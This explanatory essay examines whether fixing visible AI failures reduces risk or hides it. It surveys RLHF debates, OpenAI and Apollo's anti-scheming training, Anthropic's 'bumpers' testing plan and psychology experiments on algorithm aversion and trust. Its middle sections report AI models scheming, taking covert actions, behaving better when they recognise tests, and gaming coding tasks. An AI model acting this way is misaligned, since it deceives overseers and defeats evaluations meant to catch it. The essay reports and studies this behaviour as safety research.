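John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, told Dai that he distrusts any argument that people should not improve something because others will respond badly. He said the standard reply is that "good things are good", and a more sophisticated one is to work on the bad response instead. Dai answered that people who make AI more capable could say the same. Everyone eventually wants AI that is both safe and capable, so each advance would count as good as long as others did their part. Wentworth saw a difference, because capability research builds the dangerous thing directly. Dai replied that even a very capable AI does harm only if someone deploys it too early or fails to secure it.

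Still, a fix directly reduces a known harm, while the harm Dai fears occurs only if leaders would have held the models back without the fix, which is a guess. One commenter wrote that Dai's post had made them care slightly less about protecting people from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks that use AI. If leaders would have released the models anyway, that shift in priorities only leaves people less protected.

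An older version of the dispute concerns *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and the developer trains the model to produce outputs they would rate highly. Critics argue that RLHF brought dangerous AI closer by making AI more useful and profitable. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defends it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023).

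Christiano mainly argues that researchers can't make much progress on harder problems before they have put basic solutions into practice. Few people will care that RLHF might fail in some speculative way if nobody has built it or seen the failure. Building it shows which failures are real. It also gives researchers engineering experience and reusable components for more ambitious methods, such as *debate*, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge. But he doesn't think all work on RLHF is worthwhile, and he wants researchers to explain which important failure their work addresses.

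Dai responds to this defence in a footnote to his post, asking whether less legible problems would still be safer and more valuable to work on, even if making current models behave is a necessary step towards controlling systems that people can't easily supervise. One critic objected that this comparison treats legible and illegible problems as equally easy to solve. In practice, researchers make faster progress once they can demonstrate a problem in an experiment, which is also when leaders are most likely to understand it.

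Christiano and his critics also disagree about how much RLHF sped up AI. Christiano guesses that his work at OpenAI brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. A commenter replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, whose success started a race between Google and Microsoft. The commenter estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano answered that OpenAI could have achieved much the same by training on examples of good conversations. He thinks ChatGPT succeeded because ordinary people could easily talk to it and had not realised how good language models already were. Since OpenAI changed the training, the interface and the audience together, ChatGPT's success can't show how much RLHF contributed.

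Christiano gives another reason for not holding back useful fixes. If AI remains unpleasant to use, people will underestimate it for longer, and progress may be more abrupt once they notice. He compares holding back fixes to keeping the tax system painful so that voters will oppose new taxes.

### Fixes that hide a failure

Unlike Dai, Wentworth mainly worries that fixing legible problems often makes illegible ones worse. His central example is RLHF. Training on human ratings removes the errors raters notice, but it may also reward outputs that merely convince them. Christiano accepts that some bad outputs look fine, but replies that researchers can still study models trained without RLHF, or have weak raters train a model and stronger ones check it. He even thinks RLHF makes it easier to produce realistic examples of models misleading their overseers.

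Guest and colleagues describe three ways work on alignment can give leaders a false sense of security. One is that a system may seem safer than it is. In 2017, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled the people evaluating it. Similarly, a company may believe it has blocked misuse until someone finds a jailbreak.

A technique that works well on current systems but not on more capable ones may also make people relaxed about AI in general. Guest and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, which threatened and insulted some users in early 2023. They think Microsoft could probably have used RLHF to make it less blatantly misaligned, but that it may have been good for the world that Microsoft didn't. A well-behaved Bing might have reassured people about future systems on which RLHF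 would not work. Instead, the episode made more people aware of alignment problems without doing much harm.

The third is *safety-washing*, in which a company does safety work mainly to look responsible. Such work may improve the company's reputation or help it avoid regulation while making the real risk harder to judge. Guest and colleagues also mention that leaders may simply mistake a solution to one danger for a solution to all of them. For example, a developer might stop a model from giving advice on using viruses as weapons but overlook other pathogens.

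Christiano doubts that leaving superficial problems in place makes people look for deeper solutions. When RLHF can fix a problem, he expects people to use it, or a cruder method if they do not have it. The Bing episode raised awareness, but that alone does not show that anyone looked for a deeper fix. Guest and colleagues recommend safeguards that do not depend on leaving faults in place. Outside auditors would assess high-risk systems, researchers would say whether a technique will keep working on more capable AI, and developers would remain able to restrict or withdraw a system after release.

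### Training models not to scheme

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (September 2025) shows how hard it can be to tell whether a fix has removed a failure or hidden it. OpenAI worked with Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, to reduce *scheming*, in which a model pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. As a stand-in for scheming, they measured *covert actions*, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task.

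The researchers trained versions of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about a set of principles before acting. The principles prohibit covert actions and strategic deception, and require the model to report violations and to refuse a task if it cannot comply with them. The researchers then tested the models on 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. Different researchers had built these independently of the training tasks, so the models could not pass just by repeating what they had practised. OpenAI also ran a separate internal test on conversations that resemble real use of ChatGPT, in which a model might, for example, claim to have improved a user's code when it had not.

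| Test | Before training | After training | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% | 32.5 |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 29 |
| Deception in realistic chats | 31.4% | 14.2% | 2.2 |

OpenAI warns that the chat test used a different method, so the results are not directly comparable. But the gap would still matter to a company deciding how widely to use such a model. Under the break-even rule, the company could use the model roughly thirty times as much before total failures rose above their old level if it went by the first two results, but little more than twice as much if it went by the third. Some rare but serious failures also remained after the training.

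The gap may have arisen because the anti-scheming training made the models better at recognising tests. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed thoughts about being tested from the models' written reasoning, and rarer when they added such thoughts. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

A model's measured rate of covert action could fall sharply even if its behaviour in ordinary use stayed the same. In an extreme, invented case, a model acts covertly 13% of the time when it believes it is not being tested, and never when it suspects a test. If it recognises no tests before training and 97% of them afterwards, its measured rate falls from 13% to about 0.4%. OpenAI claims only that awareness of tests could explain some of the actual reduction, and the fall in the chat test is some evidence that the training changed more than the model's awareness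 of tests.

Repeating the same tests would not resolve the doubt, because a model that has stopped scheming and one that has learned to hide it can produce the same results. The researchers therefore looked for signs of intent in the models' written reasoning. This works only if developers don't train models to make their reasoning look good, because that training could teach the models to hide their intentions there too.

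### The doomed climber and the bowling bumpers

A rock climber who is four feet off the ground asks for chalk to improve her grip. If a bystander is certain that she will fall sooner or later, giving her the chalk only means that she falls from higher up. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, apply this reasoning to AI. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, and they argue from four premises:

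1. AI will certainly fail at some point.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures increase how powerful we should expect AI to be when it first fails.
4. People should not do things that they expect to make the world worse.

Together, these premises imply that people should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and challenge anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which premise is wrong. They do not object to sterilising surgical instruments or using checklists in aircraft maintenance, because these precautions do not obviously make the instruments or aircraft more dangerous over time.

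The argument depends heavily on how certain failure is. Suppose that AI without safety measures is certain to cause a disaster with 1 unit of harm, while AI with them might last longer and cause a disaster with 10 units. If the larger disaster is also certain, the safety measures make things worse. If they reduce its probability to below 10%, they are worth having.

Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons for doubting that safety can improve fast enough. Safety measures depend on fallible people and equipment. Near-perfect safety requires great precision, which causing damage does not. And even if AI's power to protect people grows as fast as its power to harm them, a brief imbalance could be enough for a disaster, which will be worse the later it comes. In a later exchange with critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne give further reasons to doubt that alignment will succeed, including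 that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human goals. These are all reasons to expect failures, but they do not make a failure certain.

Another difficulty is that the argument focuses on the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city. Someone who can save only the village should obviously do so, even though the first attack will then be larger. They reply that an AI catastrophe is less certain than the later attacks in this story, and that an early disaster might prompt precautions against a bigger one. Like Dai's argument, this reply assumes that visible failures make people more careful. A reader of the paper's abstract on the forum LessWrong objected that it overlooks stopping development, the measure that matters most to some advocates of AI safety. Stopping would not let AI become more powerful before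 its first failure.

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* also assumes that attempts to align AI may fail, but it proposes to catch the failures early. A developer trains a model and examines it with several largely independent methods, such as studying its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If a warning sign appears, the developer looks for the cause, goes back to an earlier stage of training and tries again. The developer also keeps monitoring the model after release. Anthropic is betting that a fairly small number of attempts will produce a model without warning signs, and that such a model is very likely to be aligned.

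No single method needs to be reliable if a developer combines several independent ones. In an invented example where each method misses a dangerous model 30% of the time, two methods both miss it 9% of the time, and six all miss it only about 0.07% of the time. Repeated attempts make it more likely that a dangerous model gets through. If five attempts each produce a dangerous model, the chance that at least one gets through is about 38% with two methods and less than 0.4% with six. But if 5% of dangerous models can recognise and evade every test, at least 5% will get through on the first attempt, however many methods the developer uses.

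Anthropic acknowledges this weakness. It thinks a developer with excellent versions of all its proposed methods might repeat the process thousands of times without undermining them, but a handful of attempts could be too many for a developer with only two or three. It therefore wants developers to correct the cause of a warning sign, not just the first symptoms. When tests of partly trained versions of its model Claude 3.7 found signs that it was gaming coding tasks, changes to the training only partially solved the problem.

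Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this kind of trial and error in *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that AI systems weak enough to study safely will differ in critical ways from the first ones powerful enough to cause irreversible harm, so a system that behaves well 95% of the time today may still lead to catastrophe later. Anthropic agrees that its methods will probably become unreliable for systems that reason much better than people do. It hopes that AI at about the level of human experts will by then be doing much of the safety research. By the reasoning of Cappelen and colleagues, Anthropic's methods could end up increasing the danger unless this AI speeds up safety research more than it speeds up the arrival of more dangerous systems.

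## Experiments on what people do after seeing an AI fail

Wei Dai and the philosophers who described the doomed climber both assume people become more careful after seeing AI fail. Psychologists can test part of this assumption in the laboratory. They show a system's mistakes to a randomly chosen group of participants, then ask all the participants whether to rely on the system or on a person.

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey ran five experiments in which people bet on either a statistical model or a human forecaster. In the first, 361 people played a business school's admissions officer. They saw data on real past students, such as test scores and interview quality, and forecast each student's performance as a percentile of the class. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same data.

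Some participants made 15 practice forecasts about students and learned the true result after each one. Others saw the model's forecasts and the true results, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students, with $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth. In a later experiment, 1,036 people recruited online ranked US states by number of departing airline passengers, with up to $1 at stake on a single forecast.

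*Algorithm Aversion* shows the choices only in a chart. *An example data analysis* reanalyzes the original data and gives the counts for the student task, and *Reproducing the original findings* does the same for the airline task.

| What participants saw before choosing | Bet on the model, student task | Bet on the model, airline task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% | 54% |
| Their own forecasts | 63% | 60% |
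| The model's forecasts | 26% | 44% |
| Both | 23% | 42% |

Seeing the model perform cut the share of people who bet on it from 64% to 24% in the student task and from 57% to 43% in the airline task. Seeing their own mistakes made no significant difference. Yet people's average errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the student experiments and 90–97% larger in the airline ones.

Dietvorst and colleagues call this *algorithm aversion*, which means preferring a human to a better-performing algorithm, typically after seeing the algorithm err. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both the human and the model practice forecasts saw the model do better. They were still usually less likely to bet on the model than people who had not seen it perform, although in a smaller airline experiment the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.11).

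Part of the lost confidence was a reasonable correction. In the student task, people who had not seen the model perform guessed that it would come within 5 percentiles of the truth about 47% of the time. Its earnings imply a real figure of about 18%. People who had seen the model's forecasts guessed 28%, or 37% if they had also made their own, which was still too high. The group that had done both overestimated itself proportionally more, putting its own success rate at 32% when the real figure for participants was about 14%. On average, this group still thought the model was more accurate than they were, but only 23% of its members bet on it.

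High expectations may therefore make a visible failure hurt a developer more. In the airline task, people with no practice expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6 right. No group saw an error-free model, so the experiments cannot fully separate the effect of errors from other effects of watching a model work.

### When people prefer the algorithm

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite preference. In one experiment, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. Everyone got the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. Some read that it came from an algorithm, and others read that it was the average of earlier participants' guesses. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged those guesses.

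The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

*weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)*

Someone who guesses 143 pounds, sees advice of 163 and then guesses 152 has moved 9 of the 20 pounds towards the advice, a weight of 45%. That was the average when people thought the advice came from an algorithm. When they thought it came from other people, the average was 30%, equivalent to a second guess of 149. The difference is 0.42 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. Logg and colleagues call this *algorithm appreciation*. They also found it when people forecast the ranking of pop songs (37% against 21%) and predicted whom a stranger would find attractive (38% against 26%). They asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

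The two sets of findings are compatible. Logg's participants did not see the algorithm make mistakes, and most of Dietvorst's participants who had not seen the model perform also chose it. People seem to start out willing to use an algorithm and become less willing when they see how often it is wrong. Their willingness also depends on whose judgement the algorithm would replace. People tend to overrate their own judgement, and Logg and colleagues found that participants preferred the algorithm less strongly when the alternative was their own estimate. Dietvorst's participants were likewise more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves.

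*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) is a meta-analysis that, according to MIT Sloan, covers more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. It found that people tended to prefer AI when they thought it was more capable than humans and the task did not require personal treatment, as in forecasting a product's sales. They preferred humans if either condition was not met. On this account, seeing an AI fail makes people less willing to use it because it seems less capable, and a fix can reverse that. But a patient who wants a doctor to consider her as an individual may still refuse an AI diagnosis after the fix.

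Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analysed 440 results from 76,142 participants and found a slight aversion to AI among consumers, 0.21 standard deviations on average. If responses follow a bell curve, a random person responding to AI would be less favourable than a random person responding to the alternative about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Zehnle and colleagues argue that the aversion depends strongly on context, is changing quickly and often results from the way researchers study it. Both meta-analyses mainly concern people's general attitudes to AI, so they are less informative about how people react to a failure.

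In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller followed 87 people through a series of forecasts to see how they responded to bad advice from a generally good adviser. The results did not confirm algorithm aversion, but an experiment this small could have missed a modest effect.

### Which failures cost most trust

People lose more trust over errors that they would not have made themselves. In two experiments, participants searched for targets with an automated aid that failed either on trials people find easy or on difficult ones. Errors on easy trials undermined trust in the aid. A participant who sees an aid miss an obvious target may reasonably doubt that it can find a hidden one. For AI, this inference can be wrong, because a system may fail at things people find easy and still outperform them at harder ones. A fix that removes only the errors on easy cases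 could therefore restore a lot of trust without making the system better at difficult ones.

In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), participants completed 40 trials in which they tried to recognise an image they had seen before, first alone and then with a recommendation from an automated aid. They rated their trust in the aid after each trial. Wrong recommendations changed trust more than correct ones. A wrong recommendation also lowered trust more if the participant's final answer was wrong, and marginally more if the participant had answered correctly before seeing it.

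People therefore judge a failure partly by its outcome. Suppose two hospitals use the same dosing tool and it makes the same mistake at both. A pharmacist catches the mistake at the first hospital, but a patient receives the wrong dose at the second. Staff at the second hospital will probably lose more trust in the tool, although it is equally dangerous at both.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey also found that the failures of an aid that diagnosed faults affected people's trust in it, and how carefully they checked it, more strongly than its correct recommendations did. Participants used the aid while supervising a system, and the researchers varied how long they used it before it failed.

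An early failure can do more lasting damage than a later one, even if both lower trust by the same amount, because the user may quit before seeing correct answers that might have restored it. In an invented example, a user starts with 55 points of trust, gains 1 for each correct answer, loses 10 for each error and quits below 50. If the first answer is wrong, trust falls to 45 and the user quits. If the error comes after 20 correct answers, trust falls from 75 to 65 and the user stays.

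Correcting an AI's errors can also lower people's trust in it. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) had people review boxes that a simulated system had drawn around objects in photographs. Some participants only said whether the system was right, while others adjusted the boxes by hand. Those who adjusted the boxes thought the system was less accurate and trusted it less. Participants in every group thought the system was getting worse, although its accuracy stayed constant.

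The results differed for a more subjective task, in which participants adjusted a list of the words that best identified a text's topic. Making corrections did not lower their trust, and they thought the system was improving when it was not. If a hospital asks its staff whether a tool has become better or worse, their answers may therefore depend more on the kind of work they do with it than on how the tool has changed.

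### Errors that people miss

A failure can only lower trust in these ways if someone notices it. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested this with AI models that explain their answers step by step. They used 400 scenarios, each an image with some text, in which a model judged whether something was morally acceptable and gave its reasoning. They left some of the reasoning sound and planted one of three errors in the rest: a missing necessary step (*omission*), an inconsistency (*contradiction*) or an invented detail (*hallucination*).

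Each of 800 online participants saw one example. They said whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the judgement, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Average trust | Coefficient for reporting an error | Coefficient for trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 | – | – |
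| Omission | 39.4% | 2.86 | +1.33 | −0.37 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 | +2.59 | −0.90 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 2.22 | +2.47 | −1.01 |

The coefficients compare each type of error with sound reasoning. The trust coefficients are points on the 7-point scale. The reporting coefficients are changes in the log odds that a participant would report an error, so an omission multiplied those odds by e^1.33, or about 3.8. A contradiction multiplied them by about 13 and a hallucination by about 12.

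Omissions lowered trust, though much less than the other errors did. Park and colleagues describe trust as largely unchanged by omissions, but the fall of 0.37 points is statistically significant and about two fifths as large as the fall from a contradiction.

Much of the difference seems to come from how often people noticed each error. When the reasoning was flawed, participants who reported an error gave the system an average trust rating of 1.99. Those who missed it gave 3.12, close to the 3.23 for sound reasoning. If these two averages applied to every type of error, differences in detection alone would put average trust at about 2.7 for omissions, 2.3 for contradictions and 2.4 for hallucinations. That would explain roughly half to two thirds of the gap in trust between omissions and the other errors. The estimate is rough because the researchers did not control who noticed an error.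 People who already distrusted AI may have been more likely to report one, and some participants reported errors in sound reasoning.

Making the model sound more certain, with phrases such as "without doubt", also lowered the odds that a participant would report an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording, but trust hardly changed. A developer could thus hide some failures just by changing a model's tone.

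Using other models as checkers may not solve the problem. Six AI models that looked for the same errors caught 70–94% of contradictions but only 30–68% of omissions. Asking specifically about omissions raised detection to 90%, but the checker also flagged half of the sound examples. Omissions were also the most common error in these models' own reasoning.

The experiment concerned moral judgements, and some participants may have thought the missing steps too obvious to mention. But if people overlook omissions in medical text too, a hospital would notice drug names that a transcription tool invented much sooner than allergies it left out.

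### From participants to institutions

These experiments show that seeing a failure can change what an individual does, but they cannot show how much it would affect an organisation's decisions. In Dietvorst's student task, participants who bet on their own forecasts instead of the model's lost an average of 40 cents. If a hospital rejects a better diagnostic tool, patients may die, so it has more reason to examine the evidence. It also has more reason to fear a failure, since the model's inaccurate forecasts in the experiment hurt nobody.

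Professional experience may not prevent algorithm aversion. In another of Logg and colleagues' experiments, national security experts who regularly made forecasts relied less on an algorithm's advice than lay people did, which made the experts' forecasts less accurate.

Most of these participants also had fewer options than an organisation. Dietvorst's participants made one choice, which covered every paid forecast, whereas a hospital can try a tool on one ward or have doctors check its output. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts even slightly. Organisations can also revisit their decisions. *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience* suggests that aversion may weaken when people face the same decision repeatedly, with clear feedback and money at stake.

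Group decisions can make an effect larger or smaller. Suppose a committee of five decides by majority vote whether to use a model, and its members vote independently, with the same probabilities as participants in the student task. The committee approves the model about 75% of the time if its members have not seen it perform and about 10% of the time if they have. That is a difference of 65 percentage points, compared with 40 for individuals. Real committee members influence each other, and a persuasive chair or an expert report could easily reverse the result.

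In the laboratory, the person who sees the failure also chooses whether to use the system and bears the consequences of a bad choice. In a hospital, a nurse may see the failure, but a purchasing committee chooses the system and a patient bears the consequences. If nobody reports the failure to the committee, it may have no effect on the purchase, even if every nurse on a ward has noticed it.

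## Experiments on systems that improve but still fail

A committee that rejected a tool because of its mistakes may have to decide again when the vendor offers a better version. Algorithm aversion would lead some staff to keep avoiding the tool. Others may return to it too readily, assume it no longer fails, and stop looking for the remaining errors.

### Whether trust returns

*Trust repair* means restoring trust after a system has failed. Its two core strategies are explanation and correction, which *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) traces to a 2018 paper by de Visser and colleagues. A vendor whose transcription tool invented drug names could explain why or correct the notes. Such steps seem to restore some lost trust. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Han and Ko in which obvious errors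 sharply reduced trust and later corrections could partly repair it.

*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites work by Pareek and colleagues, who found that just telling users about an update can help repair trust. It also cites Zhang and colleagues, who found that users often keep trusting a system after an update makes it worse. Announcing an update might therefore restore trust whether or not the fix works.

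Ding and colleagues built a chatbot that tracks trust during use. It estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the user trusts the system and how trustworthy the system is. The first estimate is based mainly on whether the user adopts the system's answers, and the second on an observer's ratings. If the user's trust exceeds the system's trustworthiness by more than a set threshold, the chatbot classes this as over-trust and responds. Over 15 sessions on hiring, finance and law, the researchers observed corrections in six cases of over-trust. The corrections narrowed the gap in all six, although the design had prescribed explanations instead.

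Six cases are too few to show that corrections work better. The gap between trust and trustworthiness can also narrow without any change in the user's trust. If trust stays at 0.8 while a correction raises trustworthiness from 0.5 to 0.7, the gap shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1.

Raw comparisons can also overstate how much a mistake changes people's behaviour. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants judged images and could revise their beliefs after seeing an AI's recommendation. When the AI had contradicted a belief that a participant held very strongly, and the participant had barely revised it, participants revised their beliefs on the next task in 10.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% of other cases. But differences between participants, rounds and the strength of initial beliefs explained most of this gap. Once the analysis accounted for them, the gap shrank to 0.7 percentage points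 and could have been due to chance.

A failure after a claimed fix gives people an extra reason for distrust because it is also evidence that the fix didn't work. The invented system from earlier failed once in 100 uses until a fix supposedly cut this to once in 500. A doctor who thinks the fix is 80% likely to have worked should lower that to about 44% if the system fails on the next use, and to 14% if it fails again on the one after. Each failure divides the odds that the fix worked by five, while each success raises them by less than 1%, so it takes about 200 successes to offset one failure. People who react more strongly to errors than to correct answers may therefore be reasoning well. An apology or a promise is easy for a vendor to make, so it should count for less than a long clean record.

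### Claimed accuracy and experience

Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested what happens when a system performs better or worse than people were told to expect. In their main experiment, 1,994 people predicted whether each of 40 speed daters would want to see their date again. After each prediction, they saw a model's answer and could change their own. Some had read that the model was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on earlier data, while others had read no accuracy figure. Everyone saw the same predictions from the model. Halfway through, participants learned their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was 80%.

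Yin and colleagues measured how often people switched to the model's answer after disagreeing with it. Before the feedback, the stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in switching. Afterwards it explained 1.4%, which was still statistically significant. Paying some participants 10 cents for each correct answer made no significant difference, though they caution that stakes might matter to doctors making life-or-death decisions.

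In a second experiment, with 757 people, the stated accuracy was either 60% or 90%. This figure still affected switching if the model then got all of the first 20 cases right, but had no detectable effect if the model got only 55% of them right. A third experiment, with 1,042 people, widened the gap to 50% versus 90%, and the stated figure had an effect even when the model performed badly. The observed accuracy affected trust regardless of the stated figure.

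Yin and colleagues also explored how individuals changed their minds. People tended to trust the model more if it had outperformed them, but not if it had fallen far short of its stated accuracy. A developer that exaggerates a fix may therefore lose users even if its system performs better than they do.

Participants had good reason to treat the two low scores differently. A model that is 90% accurate will get 16 or fewer of 20 cases right about 13% of the time, so a score of 80% is unremarkable. It will get 11 or fewer right less than 0.01% of the time, so a score of 55% is strong evidence against the claim. Tests of high-stakes systems are rarely this clear. A small pilot reveals little about rare failures, so hospital staff may have little besides the vendor's figure to rely on.

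Even good evidence of an improvement may not change how people use a system. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) separates three ways feedback can fail. People's stated beliefs may not change, may change in the right direction but by too little, or may change without affecting how much they rely on the system. In the third case, a nurse might agree that a dosing tool has improved but still recalculate every dose by hand.

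### Better systems with new errors

People who work with an imperfect system learn where it fails. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, studied what happens when an update makes that knowledge outdated. They give the example of a doctor who uses a 95% accurate tool to predict which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but errs on elderly patients, and the doctor does not know about these errors.

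To test this, the researchers had online workers play a game with an AI called Marvin, which judged whether objects were defective. For each object, a worker could accept Marvin's answer, gaining 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or pay to have the answer computed, for a net gain of zero. Marvin was right 80% of the time. Its errors followed a pattern that workers could learn from experience, such as failing on blue squares.

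After 75 of the 150 rounds, some workers got an update that made Marvin 85% accurate. One group's update only removed errors, so that Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares. Another group's update added errors on objects that Marvin had judged correctly. Workers did better after the update that only removed errors. Those who faced new errors did worse than workers who got no update, because they had to learn the pattern again.

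The payoffs show how large the loss can be. The table covers an extreme case, in which a worker knew Marvin's old errors perfectly and an incompatible update replaces all of them with errors elsewhere.

| Marvin's accuracy | Worker's knowledge | Average earnings per object |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, no update | Knows the errors | 3.2 cents |
| 85%, old errors only | Keeps old habits | 3.2 cents |
| 85%, new errors only | Keeps old habits | 0.2 cents |
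| 85%, either update | Learns the new pattern | 3.4 cents |

In the third row, the worker still computes the answers herself for the 20% of objects on which Marvin used to fail. She accepts its answers for the other 80%, and these are now right for 65% of all objects and wrong for 15%. At best, the update is worth 0.2 cents per object to her, but until she adapts it can cost her 3 cents. In the game, she sees her score after every round and can adapt quickly. The doctor in the readmission example may wait weeks to learn that a prediction was wrong.

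Bansal and colleagues also measured how often real updates introduce new errors. Their *compatibility score* is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. They trained models to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training set improved every model, but the compatibility scores ranged from only 40% to 76%. One model of hospital deaths improved clearly overall but got wrong 60% of the cases its predecessor had got right. Most product updates probably change a model less than these did.

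A high score can be misleading for a very accurate system. In the readmission example, the old version is right on 95 of 100 patients and the new one is wrong on 2. Even if both errors are new, the score is 93/95, or about 98%. Suppose the doctor knew the old version well enough to catch four of its five errors. She missed one error per 100 patients before the update, and would miss two after it if she trusted the tool on both patients. A buyer would need to know which patients the new errors affect as well as how many there are.

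Developers can train a model to avoid new errors by minimising

*ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right*

Loss measures how far the model's predictions are from the truth, and λ sets how much extra weight to give new errors. At λ = 0, the developer ignores compatibility. In tests of this method, Bansal and colleagues could make updates noticeably more compatible with little drop in performance, but pushing compatibility further made the models less accurate. The method makes updates easier to adapt to, but it doesn't find errors that both versions share.

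### A little control

People may be willing to use an imperfect system that hasn't improved if they can change its output. Dietvorst and colleagues asked 288 people in a laboratory to forecast how 20 high school students had done on a maths test. Participants could use a statistical model and knew that its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

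A second experiment, with 816 people online, varied how much participants could adjust the model's forecasts. The share choosing the model was 47% when they could make no adjustments, 71% when they could adjust by up to either 10 or 5 percentiles, and 68% when they could adjust by up to 2. Most participants did not use the full adjustment allowed. Those who could adjust by up to 2 percentiles changed the forecasts by an average of 1.33.

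In these experiments, letting people adjust the model's forecasts made their own forecasts more accurate, mainly because it persuaded them to use a model that was better than they were. In a third experiment, with 818 people, those who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts in a first round were more likely to think it superior and to choose it again after learning how they had done. But an adjustment of 2 percentiles could reduce an average error of 17.5 only to 15.5, even if every change went in the right direction. A vendor could similarly add an override button that makes a tool much more acceptable but hardly any safer. Whether that helps patients depends on how the tool compares with what the hospital would use instead.

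### AI that corrects human experts

An institution can also make a human expert's errors less harmful by adding an AI that catches them. Kim and colleagues studied how this affects the trust of the people the expert serves. In their first experiment, 157 people played students planning a course schedule with a human advisor. In some versions, the student picked an invalid course and the advisor missed it at first. The advisor then found the mistake by checking a rule book, asked an AI to check the schedule, or received an automatic warning from an AI. Every student ended up with a valid schedule.

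Participants rated how likely they were to use the advisor again, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| How the schedule was checked | No advisor error | Advisor error, corrected | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor with a rule book | 6.36 | 4.39 | 1.97 |
| AI, when the advisor asked | 6.10 | 4.89 | 1.21 |
| AI, automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 | 0.61 |

Trust in the advisor fell even though the error did no harm. Trust in the AI did not change significantly, even though the AI had corrected the error. The falls in the table suggest that AI may have reduced the loss of trust in the advisor, but the differences between them were not statistically significant. About a third of the gap between the largest and smallest falls comes from the lower starting score in the automatic group. With only 22 to 29 people in each group, the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest effect.

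Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) then repeated the experiment in a medical setting. They asked 166 people to watch a simulated ultrasound and imagine they were being scanned for a blood clot in the leg. The technician either made no errors or made two and corrected them with a reference book or an AI. Across both experiments, errors lowered all eight ratings of the human expert but had no significant effect on ratings of the AI.

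In the medical experiment, people rated the technician's expertise at an average of 5.71 out of 7 when an AI monitored the scan automatically, compared with 4.61 when no AI was present. These averages combine scans with and without errors, so they do not show that the AI softened the effect of an error. In an exploratory analysis, automatic monitoring made people more willing to use the technician again after a scan without errors. It may therefore help the reputations of competent experts more than those of experts who make mistakes.

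Such a safeguard makes patients safer but also shows them more failures. A hospital that judged it by patients' trust could remove it because it caught errors. The AI was always right in both experiments, so the experiments cannot show how patients would react to a safeguard that missed an error.

### Whether people keep checking

In most hospitals the roles are reversed, and people check the AI. *Automation complacency* means checking an automated system less carefully because it is usually right. It is the user's counterpart to risk compensation by developers, and it can cancel a fix even if nobody uses the system more. The number of errors that get through depends on both the system and the checker:

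*errors that get through = number of outputs × error rate × share of errors missed*

In an invented example, a fix cuts a system's error rate from 2% to 0.5%, but checkers who used to catch 90% of errors now catch only 50%:

| Per 10,000 outputs | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
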